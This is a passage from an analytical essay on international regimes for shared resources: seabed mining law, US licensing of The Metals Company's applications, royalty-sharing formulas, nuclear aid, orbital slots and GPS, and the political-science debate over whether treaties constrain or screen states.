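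The Seabed Arms Control Treaty, which opened for signature in February 1971, followed the American approach. It prohibits states from placing weapons of mass destruction, or structures for launching, storing or testing them, on the seabed beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. It did not ban the microphones or the submarines that carried nuclear missiles.

Neither superpower was planning to put nuclear missiles on the ocean floor. A missile there would have been hard to maintain, and a submarine could carry the same missile while moving to avoid detection. The treaty therefore resembles the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and its verification was similarly limited. States may observe each other's activities on the seabed if they do not interfere, and must consult if they have doubts. Few countries had the equipment to observe activities at great depths.

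The treaty did nothing about minerals, and negotiations on those took another eleven years.

### How the 1982 system was meant to work

The UN conference on the law of the sea, which began in 1973, first had to decide where the common heritage started. The resulting 1982 Convention gave each coastal state rights over resources within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and over the seabed further out where its continental shelf continues. The 200-mile zones alone cover more than a third of the ocean and contain most of the offshore oil and gas. Pardo was bitterly disappointed, because much of the income he had hoped for depended on resources that were now inside national limits.

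States had therefore lawfully claimed much of the seabed before the common heritage rule took effect. The rule applied to the rest, where the main resource at the time was nodules.

The negotiators also disagreed about who should mine them. Many developing states wanted only an international company to do it, while industrial states wanted an agency that would simply license private ones. In 1976 the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed a compromise in which both kinds of mining would go on side by side. Under the Convention, a company would get a mine like this:

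1. The company finds a member state to sponsor it. The sponsor has to make sure that the company obeys the rules.
2. It applies to the International Seabed Authority (ISA) for an area large enough for two mines, and splits the area into two parts of equal estimated value.
3. The Authority chooses one part and reserves it for developing states or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. The applicant gets the other part.
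4. If the Enterprise cannot buy suitable mining technology on the open market, the company has to sell it the technology on fair commercial terms.
5. Before commercial production, the company needs an authorisation that counts towards a limit on total seabed output.

The division into paired sites was well designed, because a company that did not know which half it would keep had good reason to make them equally valuable. The reserved half also came with the company's survey data, so developing states could start with a site that the company had already paid to explore.

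The production limit protected countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Canada, Zambia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). For roughly the first twenty years of mining, the Convention tied seabed output to growth in world demand for nickel. Consumers would have gained from cheaper metal, but exporters, both developing and industrial, used the common heritage to limit competition.

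The Enterprise needed money as well as technology. Member states were to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its other debts. A company could therefore be selling its equipment to a publicly funded competitor mining the neighbouring site.

### Why the United States passed its own law

In November 1974, before the Convention was adopted, the American mining firm Deepsea Ventures told the State Department that it had discovered a nodule deposit in the Pacific and claimed the exclusive right to mine it. The department replied that it did not grant or recognise exclusive mining rights beyond national jurisdiction. This was four years after Resolution 2749, and the American government could have recognised the claim because the company found the deposit first, as with a gold prospector's claim.

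Companies still wanted some assurance before they invested heavily, and Congress provided it in 1980 with the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. The act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American ocean and weather agency, issue exploration licences and commercial recovery permits to American citizens and companies. It disclaims American sovereignty over the seabed. *Understanding Executive Order 14285* (Derrig and Hassanali, 2025) describes the act as a backstop, because Congress expected the United States to join the Convention, which would then replace it. The act's stated purposes include encouraging a treaty that would define the common heritage of mankind.

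France, the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and Japan passed similar laws in the early to mid-1980s, and the countries involved agreed to recognise each other's licences. These "reciprocating states" controlled most of the technology for deep-sea mining. As Derrig and Hassanali argue, this made their arrangement a practical alternative to the Authority, whatever its legal status. A company with an American licence could expect the other countries most capable of mining its site to leave it alone, and could expect to sell its metal to them.

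President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the Convention. He supported most of it, including the rules on navigation, but objected to the part on seabed mining. Compulsory technology sales and production limits conflicted with his administration's belief in free markets. The United States could also be outvoted in the Authority, and a review conference held after fifteen years of commercial mining could change the system and bind states that disagreed.

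In 1984 NOAA issued four exploration licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico with unusually rich nodule deposits. For a time two rival systems allocated the seabed, and some countries used both. In 1987 France and Japan registered mine sites with the UN commission that was preparing for the Authority, as did India and the Soviet Union.

### What the 1994 agreement removed

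By the end of the 1980s the Convention was close to entering into force without most of the countries able to fund its institutions or mine under its rules. The Cold War was ending, and many developing countries had become less committed to state planning. Consultations at the United Nations led to the agreement of July 1994, which formally "implements" the mining part of the Convention but changes much of it.

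| Issue | Convention in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners could be forced to sell theirs to the Enterprise | No compulsory transfer |
| Output | A limit tied to nickel demand | No limit, but restrictions on subsidies |
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | It starts through joint ventures, and members need not finance it |
| Later changes | A review conference could bind states that disagreed | No review conference with that power |
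| Decisions | Industrial states could be outvoted in the Council | Several groups of states can each block a decision, and the largest economy has a seat |
| Paired sites | One half reserved | Kept |

The agreement kept the central rule that nobody can acquire rights in the Area except through the Authority. Developing states gave up most of the means by which they had hoped to mine the seabed themselves, and in return nearly all industrial states accepted that rule. Most of the reciprocating states soon joined the Convention, so their separate system stopped working in practice even where the national laws remained.

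The United States had obtained most of what it wanted and signed the agreement in July 1994. It has never ratified the agreement, because some Republicans have kept the Senate from approving the Convention. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* explains that the United States can attend the Authority's meetings as an observer but cannot vote there or obtain a contract from it.

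The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001. Of the 31 now active, 17 are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Governments that might once have licensed their own companies, including China, Russia, Germany and France, have instead sponsored contractors or taken out contracts themselves. This is the best evidence that the principle changed what states did. China holds more of these contracts than any other country, so it has a strong interest in defending the system.

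The Authority has been much less successful at producing rules for mining itself, which it has been drafting since 2014. The 1994 agreement lets a state that intends to apply to mine ask the Council, the Authority's 36-member governing body, to finish the rules within two years. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made this request in 2021, but the Council missed the 2023 deadline. The Council delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

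### Was it the price of metal?

Perhaps states respected the common heritage because mining the seabed would not have been profitable. Metal prices fell in the early 1980s, just as the rival licensing system was taking shape, and mining companies continued to find new deposits on land. Some of the earlier excitement about seabed mining had also been misleading, since the best-known nodule-mining ship of the 1970s, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, was really built for a CIA project to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

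Two facts make this explanation fairly strong. American companies could have applied for commercial recovery permits under the 1980 act, which allowed mining from 1988, but nobody did until 2025. And commercial mining has not begun anywhere on the deep seabed, even in national waters, where international law could not have been the main obstacle because a company needs permission only from the coastal state. Papua New Guinea, for example, licensed Nautilus Minerals to mine its seabed in 2011, but the company went bankrupt in 2019 without producing anything.

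But companies also cared about the law. Lockheed Martin, the American weapons company, holds the two surviving licences from 1984 and renewed them in 2022. Although these are American licences, Lockheed said it would mine its sites only after the Authority had finished its rules, according to Mongabay, an environmental news organisation. Lockheed may not have had much commercial interest in mining, since it sold its seabed-mining subsidiary in 2023, according to CSIS's *Between Rocks and a Hard Place*.

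High prices alone were not enough to start seabed mining either. Nickel briefly passed $50,000 a tonne in 2007, several times its usual price, but no company began mining. A spike of a few months could not justify a mine that would take years to build, especially without rules on what the owner could keep.

Price is probably a better explanation for why nobody mined the seabed than for how countries acquired exploration rights. If countries had expected the seabed to remain worthless, they would have had little reason to pay for contracts. They evidently thought it might become valuable, and they still went to the Authority to reserve their sites. We cannot tell from the record whether they would have accepted a refusal from the Authority once a profitable mine was ready to open.

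### The American applications

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, directing NOAA to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 act and requesting a report on a possible international mechanism for sharing benefits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had lobbied for the order, and its American subsidiary applied within days for two exploration licences and a recovery permit. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Miner applies to exploit deep sea under controversial Trump executive order* (2025), no company had previously asked for permission to mine under the act.

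The company already had access to the same part of the ocean through two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), which hold exploration contracts with the Authority and are sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The company had planned to apply to the Authority for a mining contract in June 2025, although the mining rules were unfinished. Its chief executive, Gerard Barron, blamed the Authority's members for the delay and told Congress that the United States was in a race with China for critical minerals.

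In January 2026 NOAA issued a rule that lets companies apply for an exploration licence and a recovery permit together. The Metals Company (TMC) submitted a new application the next day. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that the area the company wants to mine had grown from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. The company has also applied separately to explore a larger area.

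| | USA-A | USA-B |
|---|---|---|
| Permission sought | Exploration and commercial recovery | Exploration only |
| Area | About 65,000 sq km | About 122,000 sq km |
| Company's estimate of nodules | 619 million tonnes | 1.02 billion tonnes |
| NOAA certification | Decision expected by mid-December 2026 | 26 May 2026 |

Other companies soon followed. Mongabay found that at least seven had together submitted about a dozen applications for the international seabed, nine of which seemed to be active in October 2026. Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* puts the American areas at about half the combined size of those that the Authority has set aside for mining in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

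That comparison combines pending applications with existing licences. According to UA.News' *US claims to Pacific Ocean seabed areas could reach 963,000 sq km*, seven applications cover about 728,000 square kilometres, and Lockheed's two old licences cover another 235,000. The Authority's exploration contracts in the zone cover 1.23 million square kilometres, and Mongabay added the reserved sites to that figure. NOAA may reject some of the applications or reduce their size, so "half" includes areas the United States has not licensed and may never license.

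Some American applications overlap with each other, with the Authority's contracts and with sites reserved for developing countries. The Metals Company's application partly covers seabed that the Authority assigned by contract to the company's subsidiaries, which Nauru and Tonga sponsored. That seabed came from the half of earlier applications that was reserved for developing countries. If the United States issues a permit, seabed that a treaty set aside for those countries could come under American law.

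Pardo had worried about governments racing each other to claim the seabed, but a cheap licence can also attract speculators. The start-up American Deep Sea Minerals paid $100,000 to apply to explore 25 million acres of seabed surrounded by the waters of French Polynesia, the Cook Islands and Kiribati. It owns no ships or mining equipment, according to Grist's *A Bay Area financial analyst wants a piece of this mineral-rich seabed*. Coalter Lathrop, a lawyer who specialises in the law of the sea, compared its founder to someone buying cheap land after a tip that a highway was coming.

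### Is mining a freedom of the high seas?

The United States argues from the rule that the high seas are open to everyone, which lets countries fish, sail and lay cables there without permission from an international body. Kim Doster, NOAA's communications director, told Mongabay that exploring and mining the deep seabed are likewise freedoms of the high seas, "subject to a duty of reasonable regard" for other states' interests. The United States has not accepted the Convention, so on this view the Convention's ban on mining without the Authority's approval does not apply to it. Reagan's government took much the same position in 1983.

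The argument has some basis in older law. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States did ratify, lists several freedoms but leaves room for others. The 1980 act also claims no territory. A fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea, and the American government applies much the same reasoning to minerals from the seabed and the Moon.

The main reply is that the common heritage rule has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Custom requires widespread practice by states that believe they have a legal duty, and the Convention has 172 parties. Derrig and Hassanali think that American behaviour before 2025 makes it harder for the United States to deny the custom. The country took part in the Authority's work for decades, and in July 2024 its delegation said it looked forward to contributing to the Authority's success. A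 state can sometimes escape a custom by objecting to it persistently as it forms. The United States objected in the 1980s, but signing the 1994 agreement and helping to draft the Authority's rules were inconsistent with persistent objection.

American officials may have a better chance if they argue about what the rule requires. The United States has long held that the meaning of common heritage is unclear. Derrig and Hassanali suggest that the executive order's request for a report on benefit-sharing could prepare for this argument, because the government might say that its own benefit-sharing scheme satisfies the principle. Such a scheme would separate the benefits from the institution meant to control them, which is hard to reconcile with thirty years of practice through the Authority.

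The United States signed the 1994 agreement, so it may also have a duty not to defeat that agreement's object and purpose. A signatory has this duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join, and the American government has never formally said so. The duty is fairly vague, however, and it would be odd if a signature from 1994 outweighed the Senate's refusal to approve the Convention.

Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, sets aside the question of ownership. He argues that the United States must prevent serious pollution and assess environmental harm in advance, even if it has no duty to go through the Authority, because both obligations are part of customary law and rest partly on the 1958 convention. Nodule collectors stir up clouds of sediment that can drift out of the licensed area, so damage to a neighbouring site would not be a matter for the United States alone,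 even under an American licence.

A court is unlikely to settle the main dispute between governments, because the United States does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and has not joined the Convention's own system for settling disputes. Other states' duties could still affect a mining company, since Article 137 of the Convention bars its parties from recognising claims to minerals from the Area unless the owner acquired them under the Convention's rules.

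A buyer in Germany or Japan might therefore hesitate to accept American-licensed nodules, and a bank might hesitate to lend against them. This is why Derrig and Hassanali consider an American licence much weaker today than in the 1980s, when the reciprocating states would have recognised it. The American argument also weakens the licence, because if mining is a freedom that belongs to everyone, the holder has no obvious right to keep a Chinese company off the same site.

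The Metals Company seems to be reducing its dependence on foreign buyers. Its *TMC Provides Second Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) describes early work on a processing plant at Brownsville, Texas, and talks with American agencies about funding. If the company mined, refined and sold the metal under American law, non-recognition by other states would hurt it less. But the plant is still a proposal, and Allseas, the contractor whose ship would collect the nodules, has its headquarters in Switzerland, a party to the Convention. Legal pressure on contractors, insurers and lenders could therefore raise the cost of mining even if mining went ahead.

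### The cases in Hamburg and Hawaii

After The Metals Company turned to the United States, the Authority asked its Legal and Technical Commission to look for possible breaches of exploration contracts. The inquiry came to include two of the company's subsidiaries, NORI and TOML, whose contracts each cover about 75,000 square kilometres. They took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, complaining that it had identified them as possibly in breach without warning them or explaining why. NORI also feared losing its contract, which was due for renewal in July 2026.

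The chamber held a hearing on 2 and 3 July, and on 18 July it unanimously granted both companies temporary orders to protect their rights until a final decision. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), the judges found that both companies had a plausible right to know the case against them and to answer it. The Authority must give them enough information to respond and must follow due process when it considers NORI's extension.

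The orders did not approve American licensing, and they did not decide whether either company had broken its contract. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls the proceedings the first time judges have examined the legal limits of the Authority's discretion. The Metals Company brought the proceedings while asking the United States for rights outside the international system. It was relying on that system's court to protect its existing contracts, so it evidently thought they were still worth defending.

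A second case began in the United States on 30 September 2026, when the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued NOAA for certifying one of The Metals Company's exploration applications. The application was almost certainly USA-B, since NOAA had not yet certified USA-A. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says NOAA withheld material the public was entitled to review, including studies of the effects of exploration.

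The lawsuit relies on the procedures in the 1980 act, not on the principle of the common heritage of mankind. It could delay a licence, but if it succeeds, NOAA might only have to publish the documents and decide again. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the act also lets people with a valid legal interest sue permit holders who break its conditions. Miners who choose American law may therefore face lawsuits in American courts for as long as they operate.

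### What NOAA is about to decide

NOAA has told The Metals Company to expect a decision on USA-A by mid-December 2026. A Reuters report in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), describes this as a decision on the exploration licence and mining permit. But The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) says NOAA will decide only whether to certify the application. Certification would mean the company has the money and technical ability for the project and its mining plan meets the act's requirements.

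NOAA had planned to decide by the end of October but said it needed more time to review over 1,600 public comments. No news of a decision had appeared by 4 December. If NOAA certifies the application, it still has to publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments and complete the statement before it can issue a permit. The company now expects the permit before the last quarter of 2027, when it hopes to have its collection system ready.

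## Who has received the benefits promised to mankind?

People in almost every country have gained something from at least one of the four regimes, but no treaty or contract required anyone to provide most of it. The seabed regime has the clearest duty to share income, but it has had no mining income to share. Nuclear aid reaches about 150 countries and territories at the discretion of the governments that pay for it. Satellite navigation, probably the most widely used benefit, is a by-product of a military project.

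### Seabed income so far

The Law of the Sea Convention requires the International Seabed Authority to share the proceeds of mining fairly. According to the Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022), the proceeds will be royalties and other payments from mining companies. No company mines the deep seabed commercially, so there have been no royalties to share.

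For now, members pay the International Seabed Authority rather than receive money from it. The Authority spent about $12.5 million in 2025, most of which came from its members. Annual fees from exploration contractors make up roughly 18 percent of its revenue. The smallest contributions are modest. Cambodia, which joined in February 2026, owed $953 for the year. Even so, the Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) lists 49 members as at least two years behind, six of which had never paid anything. A member that owes two full years' contributions loses its vote unless the Assembly of all members accepts that the arrears were beyond the member's control.

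Developing countries have received training, which each contractor must provide and pay for. The International Seabed Authority (2026) counted 70 new training places from 11 contractors in the year to March 2026. The places included time at sea, master's fellowships and engineering placements. This training is a real benefit that developing countries are entitled to, but 70 places is a small number for an organisation with 172 members.

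Other courses depend on donations. The Authority's Partnership Fund, which pays for research and training, has raised about $2.2 million since 2022, and five governments gave it a total of about $110,000 in the latest reporting year. When the Authority and a Cameroonian institute offered a course in deep-sea diplomacy, 205 people from 39 African countries applied and 26 took part. A separate fund pays for experts from developing countries to attend the Authority's technical committee and its finance committee, which is working out how to share any royalties. By June 2026 the fund was overdrawn by $115,418.

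The sites reserved for developing states have given some of them access to seabed mining, though not on their own. Nauru and Tonga sponsor subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that would own the mines. The Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, could in theory give developing countries a more direct stake. It is still drafting model contracts for joint ventures, and the Finance Committee recommended giving it a total budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028.

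### What a royalty might be worth

The International Seabed Authority has worked for years on how to divide royalties. Its documents describe three alternative formulas, based on measures of inequality and social welfare, and a web tool that shows members what each formula would give them. In a 2025 report to the Finance Committee, Dale Squires proposed a newer formula.

Bombaka and Tippet (2026), in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, tried out the Squires formula on an imaginary group of six nodule mines in the Pacific. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned their work. They calculated the money available for sharing in three steps:

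1. Each mine pays the Authority 2 percent of the value of its metal for the first five years and 6 percent after that.
2. The Authority keeps $13 million a year for its running costs.
3. It sets aside a quarter of the royalties to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land.

| Millions of 2018 dollars a year | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of metal sold | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
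| Royalties paid to the Authority | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Left for members to share | 70 | 365 | 709 |

The companies would keep between 94 and 98 percent of the sales revenue. They would have to pay for building and running the mines out of that share, and Bombaka and Tippet say that public information does not allow a reliable estimate of profits.

Their scenario probably overstates what members would receive. They tripled an earlier estimate for two mines without allowing for lower prices once six mines were selling metal. They also deducted nothing for the Enterprise, although under the draft plans it would be funded before members received anything. Compensating countries that mine on land could take more than a quarter of the royalties if seabed metal badly hurt them. A 2028 start also looks unlikely while the mining rules are unfinished.

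Still, $365 million is a plausible sum for a year in which several mines are working. If the Authority divided it equally among its 171 member states, leaving out the European Union, each would get about $2.1 million. The members have very roughly seven billion people, so the total comes to about five cents a person. In the best years of the scenario, it would be about ten cents.

If states share benefits equally, each person in a small country gets far more than each person in a populous one. The table uses rounded populations to compare an equal split with Bombaka and Tippet's estimates for the Squires formula.

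| Country | Population | Equal split, per person | Formula, whole country | Formula, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 213 million | 1 cent | $12.2 million | 6 cents |
| Nigeria | 235 million | 1 cent | $9.9 million | 4 cents |
| South Africa | 64 million | 3 cents | $5.2 million | 8 cents |
| Botswana | 2.5 million | 85 cents | $670,000 | 27 cents |
| Seychelles | 120,000 | $17.80 | $328,000 | $2.70 |

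If every state received an equal share, a person in Seychelles would get almost 2,000 times as much as a person in Nigeria. Under the formula, the ratio falls to about 65.

The formula multiplies three numbers for each country and takes the cube root:

weight = ∛(share of population × vulnerability × opportunity)

A country's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Vulnerability is an index of how exposed a country is to shocks. The opportunity term is meant to compensate countries for circumstances they cannot control. Bombaka and Tippet estimate it by using a statistical model to predict each country's income from those circumstances, then dividing the prediction by the world average.

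In their version, the opportunity term is larger for countries whose circumstances predict a higher income, so it rewards good luck when it should make up for bad luck. Their results also don't seem to follow the cube root. Nigeria has about a thousand times as many people as São Tomé and Príncipe, so population alone should give it about ten times the weight. In their tables, it gets about 76 times as much money, and differences in vulnerability and opportunity could hardly explain the rest. They also had data for only 137 countries, so most shares would shrink once the others joined.

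The country figures are therefore rough, but the total is so small that a better formula would only divide the same few cents differently among countries.

### Cheques or a fund

These small sums help explain why the Authority might not send governments any money. In July 2025 the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority (2025) recommended developing a Common Heritage Fund as one possible way to distribute the income. The fund would pay for things like research and training. A year later the Finance Committee was still discussing whether the fund should distribute benefits directly or indirectly, and whether to put conditions on how governments use them.

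A fund could achieve more than dividing the money among states. In the six-mine scenario, the average Pacific island state would receive about $241,000 a year in the early 2030s, which would not change much in a national budget. The whole $365 million could pay for far more training than the Authority offers now, or for research ships that no small state could afford.

The disadvantage is that governments would give up some control. A state with a fixed share can demand its money, but one that applies to a fund may need a board to approve its project, so a benefit owed by right would start to look like ordinary aid. Bombaka and Tippet also object that the plans guarantee no minimum payment to developing countries, which would share only what remained after the other costs. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina were among the states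 that asked in July 2026 to keep discussing other ways of sharing.

### Nuclear aid

The IAEA already runs a fund of this sort, the Technical Cooperation Fund, which helps pay for civilian nuclear projects. The IAEA says its programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, including 36 of the least developed. The main focus was health and nutrition, followed by food and agriculture. Eisenhower had proposed using atomic energy for medicine and farming in 1953, but he also described supplying electricity to regions short of power as a special purpose. Energy was not among the programme's three main areas in 2024.

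The IAEA calculates each member's share of the Technical Cooperation Fund, but members decide whether to pay. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* describes Canada's 2026 payment as a "voluntary assessed contribution". According to IAEA figures, 111 of the 177 members paid in full in 2024, 16 paid part of their share and 50 paid nothing. The fund still reached 95 percent of its €96 million target, so the members that paid nothing must mostly have had small shares.

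That is about €91 million for the year, or roughly €600,000 for each country or territory helped, before extra donations. Seabed mining would provide a similar amount in the first years of the six-mine scenario, about $90 million in 2025 prices, but it has not started. So far, nuclear aid, which is voluntary but has regular donors, has done more for poor countries than their legal right to share in seabed mining.

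A weakness of voluntary funding is that recipients cannot insist on any particular amount. The programme depends heavily on a few rich donors. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, says EU governments and the European Commission contributed more than €26 million in 2025.

### A different kind of fuel bank

In 2019 the IAEA opened a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The uranium is used to make ordinary reactor fuel, and a member state can buy it if its normal supply breaks down for political reasons and it cannot find another supplier. The buyer must have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, and it pays the market price so that the agency can refill the bank.

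Eisenhower's bank would have taken uranium out of the nuclear powers' stockpiles and allotted it to countries that needed it. The modern bank works more like insurance and was never meant to shrink anyone's arsenal. Governments and a private American group, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, donated the money to set it up. Its main purpose is to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

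The fuel bank is useful to a country that runs its reactors on imported fuel. A country without a power reactor gets almost nothing from it, except perhaps some confidence that it could buy fuel if it built one. The bank is therefore better evidence of cooperation against the spread of weapons than of sharing with poor countries.

### Who owns the orbit above the equator?

Some developing states tried to turn the promise of shared benefits from space into property rights. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears stationary from the ground. This makes the geostationary orbit very useful for broadcasting and communications. But satellites using the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close together, so the good positions can run out.

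In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, equatorial states including Colombia, Ecuador, Kenya and Indonesia claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and was therefore a natural resource of the countries below it, and that no treaty had defined where outer space began. They treated the parts above the open ocean as the common heritage of mankind.

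Other governments rejected the claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation. The argument from gravity is also weak, since the whole Earth holds a satellite in orbit, not just the country underneath. But these states had noticed a real problem, because the countries that could launch satellites early were taking the best positions, and the ban on owning the orbit did not stop them from filling it.

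The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, usually favours whoever files for an orbital position first. In the 1980s its members agreed on an exception that reserved at least one position for every country, with frequencies for certain communications services. Each country is therefore entitled to a position without owning any part of space, but it needs a satellite, or a partner with one, to use it.

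Developing countries did less well when they asked for technology. After years of argument in the UN's space committee, the General Assembly adopted a declaration on space benefits in 1996. Under the declaration, states should pay particular attention to the needs of developing countries, but each state is free to decide all aspects of its participation in international cooperation, so a government that shares nothing could claim to have respected it.

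### Free signals and pictures

The most useful benefits from space came from outside these negotiations. The United States built the Global Positioning System for its armed forces, but lets anyone with a receiver use the civilian signal for free. Each additional user costs the United States nothing. A fishing crew from a country that has never launched a satellite can navigate with the same signal as an American crew.

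Civilian use of GPS began as a spillover from a military system, but the United States chooses to keep it open. Until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. Russia, China and the European Union built their own systems, partly so that they would not have to depend on American decisions. Poorer countries cannot do the same, but they benefit from having several free systems to choose from.

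The United States used to charge for images from its Landsat satellites but now gives them away, as the European Union does with images from its Sentinel satellites. Governments use these images to track crops, floods and forest loss. No treaty required either programme to exist or set a price for its images, so a budget cut could end the supply without breaking any promise to mankind.

### The price of an Antarctic vote

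The main benefit that the rest of the world receives from Antarctica is scientific knowledge. Under the Antarctic Treaty, states should exchange their observations and make them freely available as far as is feasible. In 1985 British scientists used measurements from Antarctica to show that the ozone layer above it was thinning badly each spring. The discovery helped bring about the international agreement to restrict the chemicals responsible, and so protected people in countries that had no connection with the continent. The treaty's rule on sharing helps such results spread, but nobody had planned this benefit when the treaty was signed in 1959.

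Any country can read the published results of Antarctic research, but the research that earns a country a vote on how Antarctica is run usually requires paying for a station or expeditions, along with ships, aircraft and fuel, year after year.

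## What gave the promises force: wording, institutions or interests?

Shared interests explain most of the restraint under the four regimes, and the mankind clauses explain little of it. Two arms treaties without such a clause, the 1963 test ban and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restrained the superpowers more than any of the four regimes did. Institutions helped where they could check what states did or withhold something states needed. Wording had smaller effects, mainly on how governments argued and what they were willing to claim openly.

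### Why good compliance proves little

A state that keeps a treaty may never have wanted to break it. In the early 1990s, many scholars of international law overlooked this possibility. They had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. Abram and Antonia Chayes, for example, blamed most violations on unclear wording, lack of capacity or unexpected change, and thought governments should solve such problems by consulting each other.

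Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments' record of complying with treaties was good but doubted the explanation for it. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may choose easy ones. In the paper's example, a school board member hears orchestras from two districts make equally few mistakes, although one district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

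Downs and his colleagues therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it. Under a deeper one, each side would gain by cheating while the other complied, so each needs to fear a penalty. If the penalty is that the other side stops cooperating for a while, the treaty holds when:

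gain from cheating once ≤ b × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

In each period, b is what a state gains from mutual compliance, n is how many periods the other side would stop cooperating, and d is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. If d is 0.95, threatening to stop for two periods deters a state that would gain up to about 1.85 times b by cheating, while threatening to stop forever deters gains of up to 19 times b.

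Downs and colleagues give an example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of a two-period breakdown in the treaty is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of a permanent breakdown cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen.

By this measure, many Cold War arms treaties were shallow. SALT II, the American–Soviet missile agreement of 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The START treaty of 1991 was deeper and cut accountable warheads by about 40 percent, but the Soviet political system was collapsing by then, which may explain the cuts better than the treaty does. The naval treaty signed in Washington after the First World War was demanding, and states broke it much more often. Two American aircraft carriers were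 nearly 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced.

Herbert Scoville, a former American arms-control official, thought the bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed were shallow too. In a paper for the Wilson Center (1977), he wrote that no nation had planned to put weapons there, because doing so made little military or economic sense. His claim is slightly too strong for space, because the Soviet Union tested a missile that nearly went into orbit.

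### Constrain or screen?

Political scientists frame this question as whether treaties constrain states or screen them. A treaty constrains states if it changes what they do, and merely screens them if it attracts states that would have behaved the same way without it.

The best-known statistical dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict everyday international payments, such as buying foreign currency to pay for imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than other members.

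But von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that much of this difference came from which states had signed. She compared Simmons's method to testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it. In her data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in the four years or so before signing. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions. After adjusting for motives that researchers cannot observe, she concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain states.

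Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign a treaty, but that signing also puts their reputation at stake, which gives them a reason to keep complying when it becomes inconvenient. They added that a government might lift restrictions early because it is preparing to sign, in which case the improvement before signing is partly an effect of the treaty.

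Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. Von Stein estimated the treaty's effect at 13 points, about half of Simmons's original estimate of 27. When Simmons and Hopkins ran von Stein's model without its correction for selection, the estimate rose only to 16 points, so most of the gap came from other choices, especially how each model allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. They then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and got a result close to 27 points.

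Simmons and Hopkins are right that screening doesn't rule out constraint. But it is less clear how much Article VIII constrained states, because the estimate changes so much with the method. A finance treaty may also be a favourable case. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies and found consistent success only in trade and finance. They thought enforcement was the only design feature that could make other treaties more effective.

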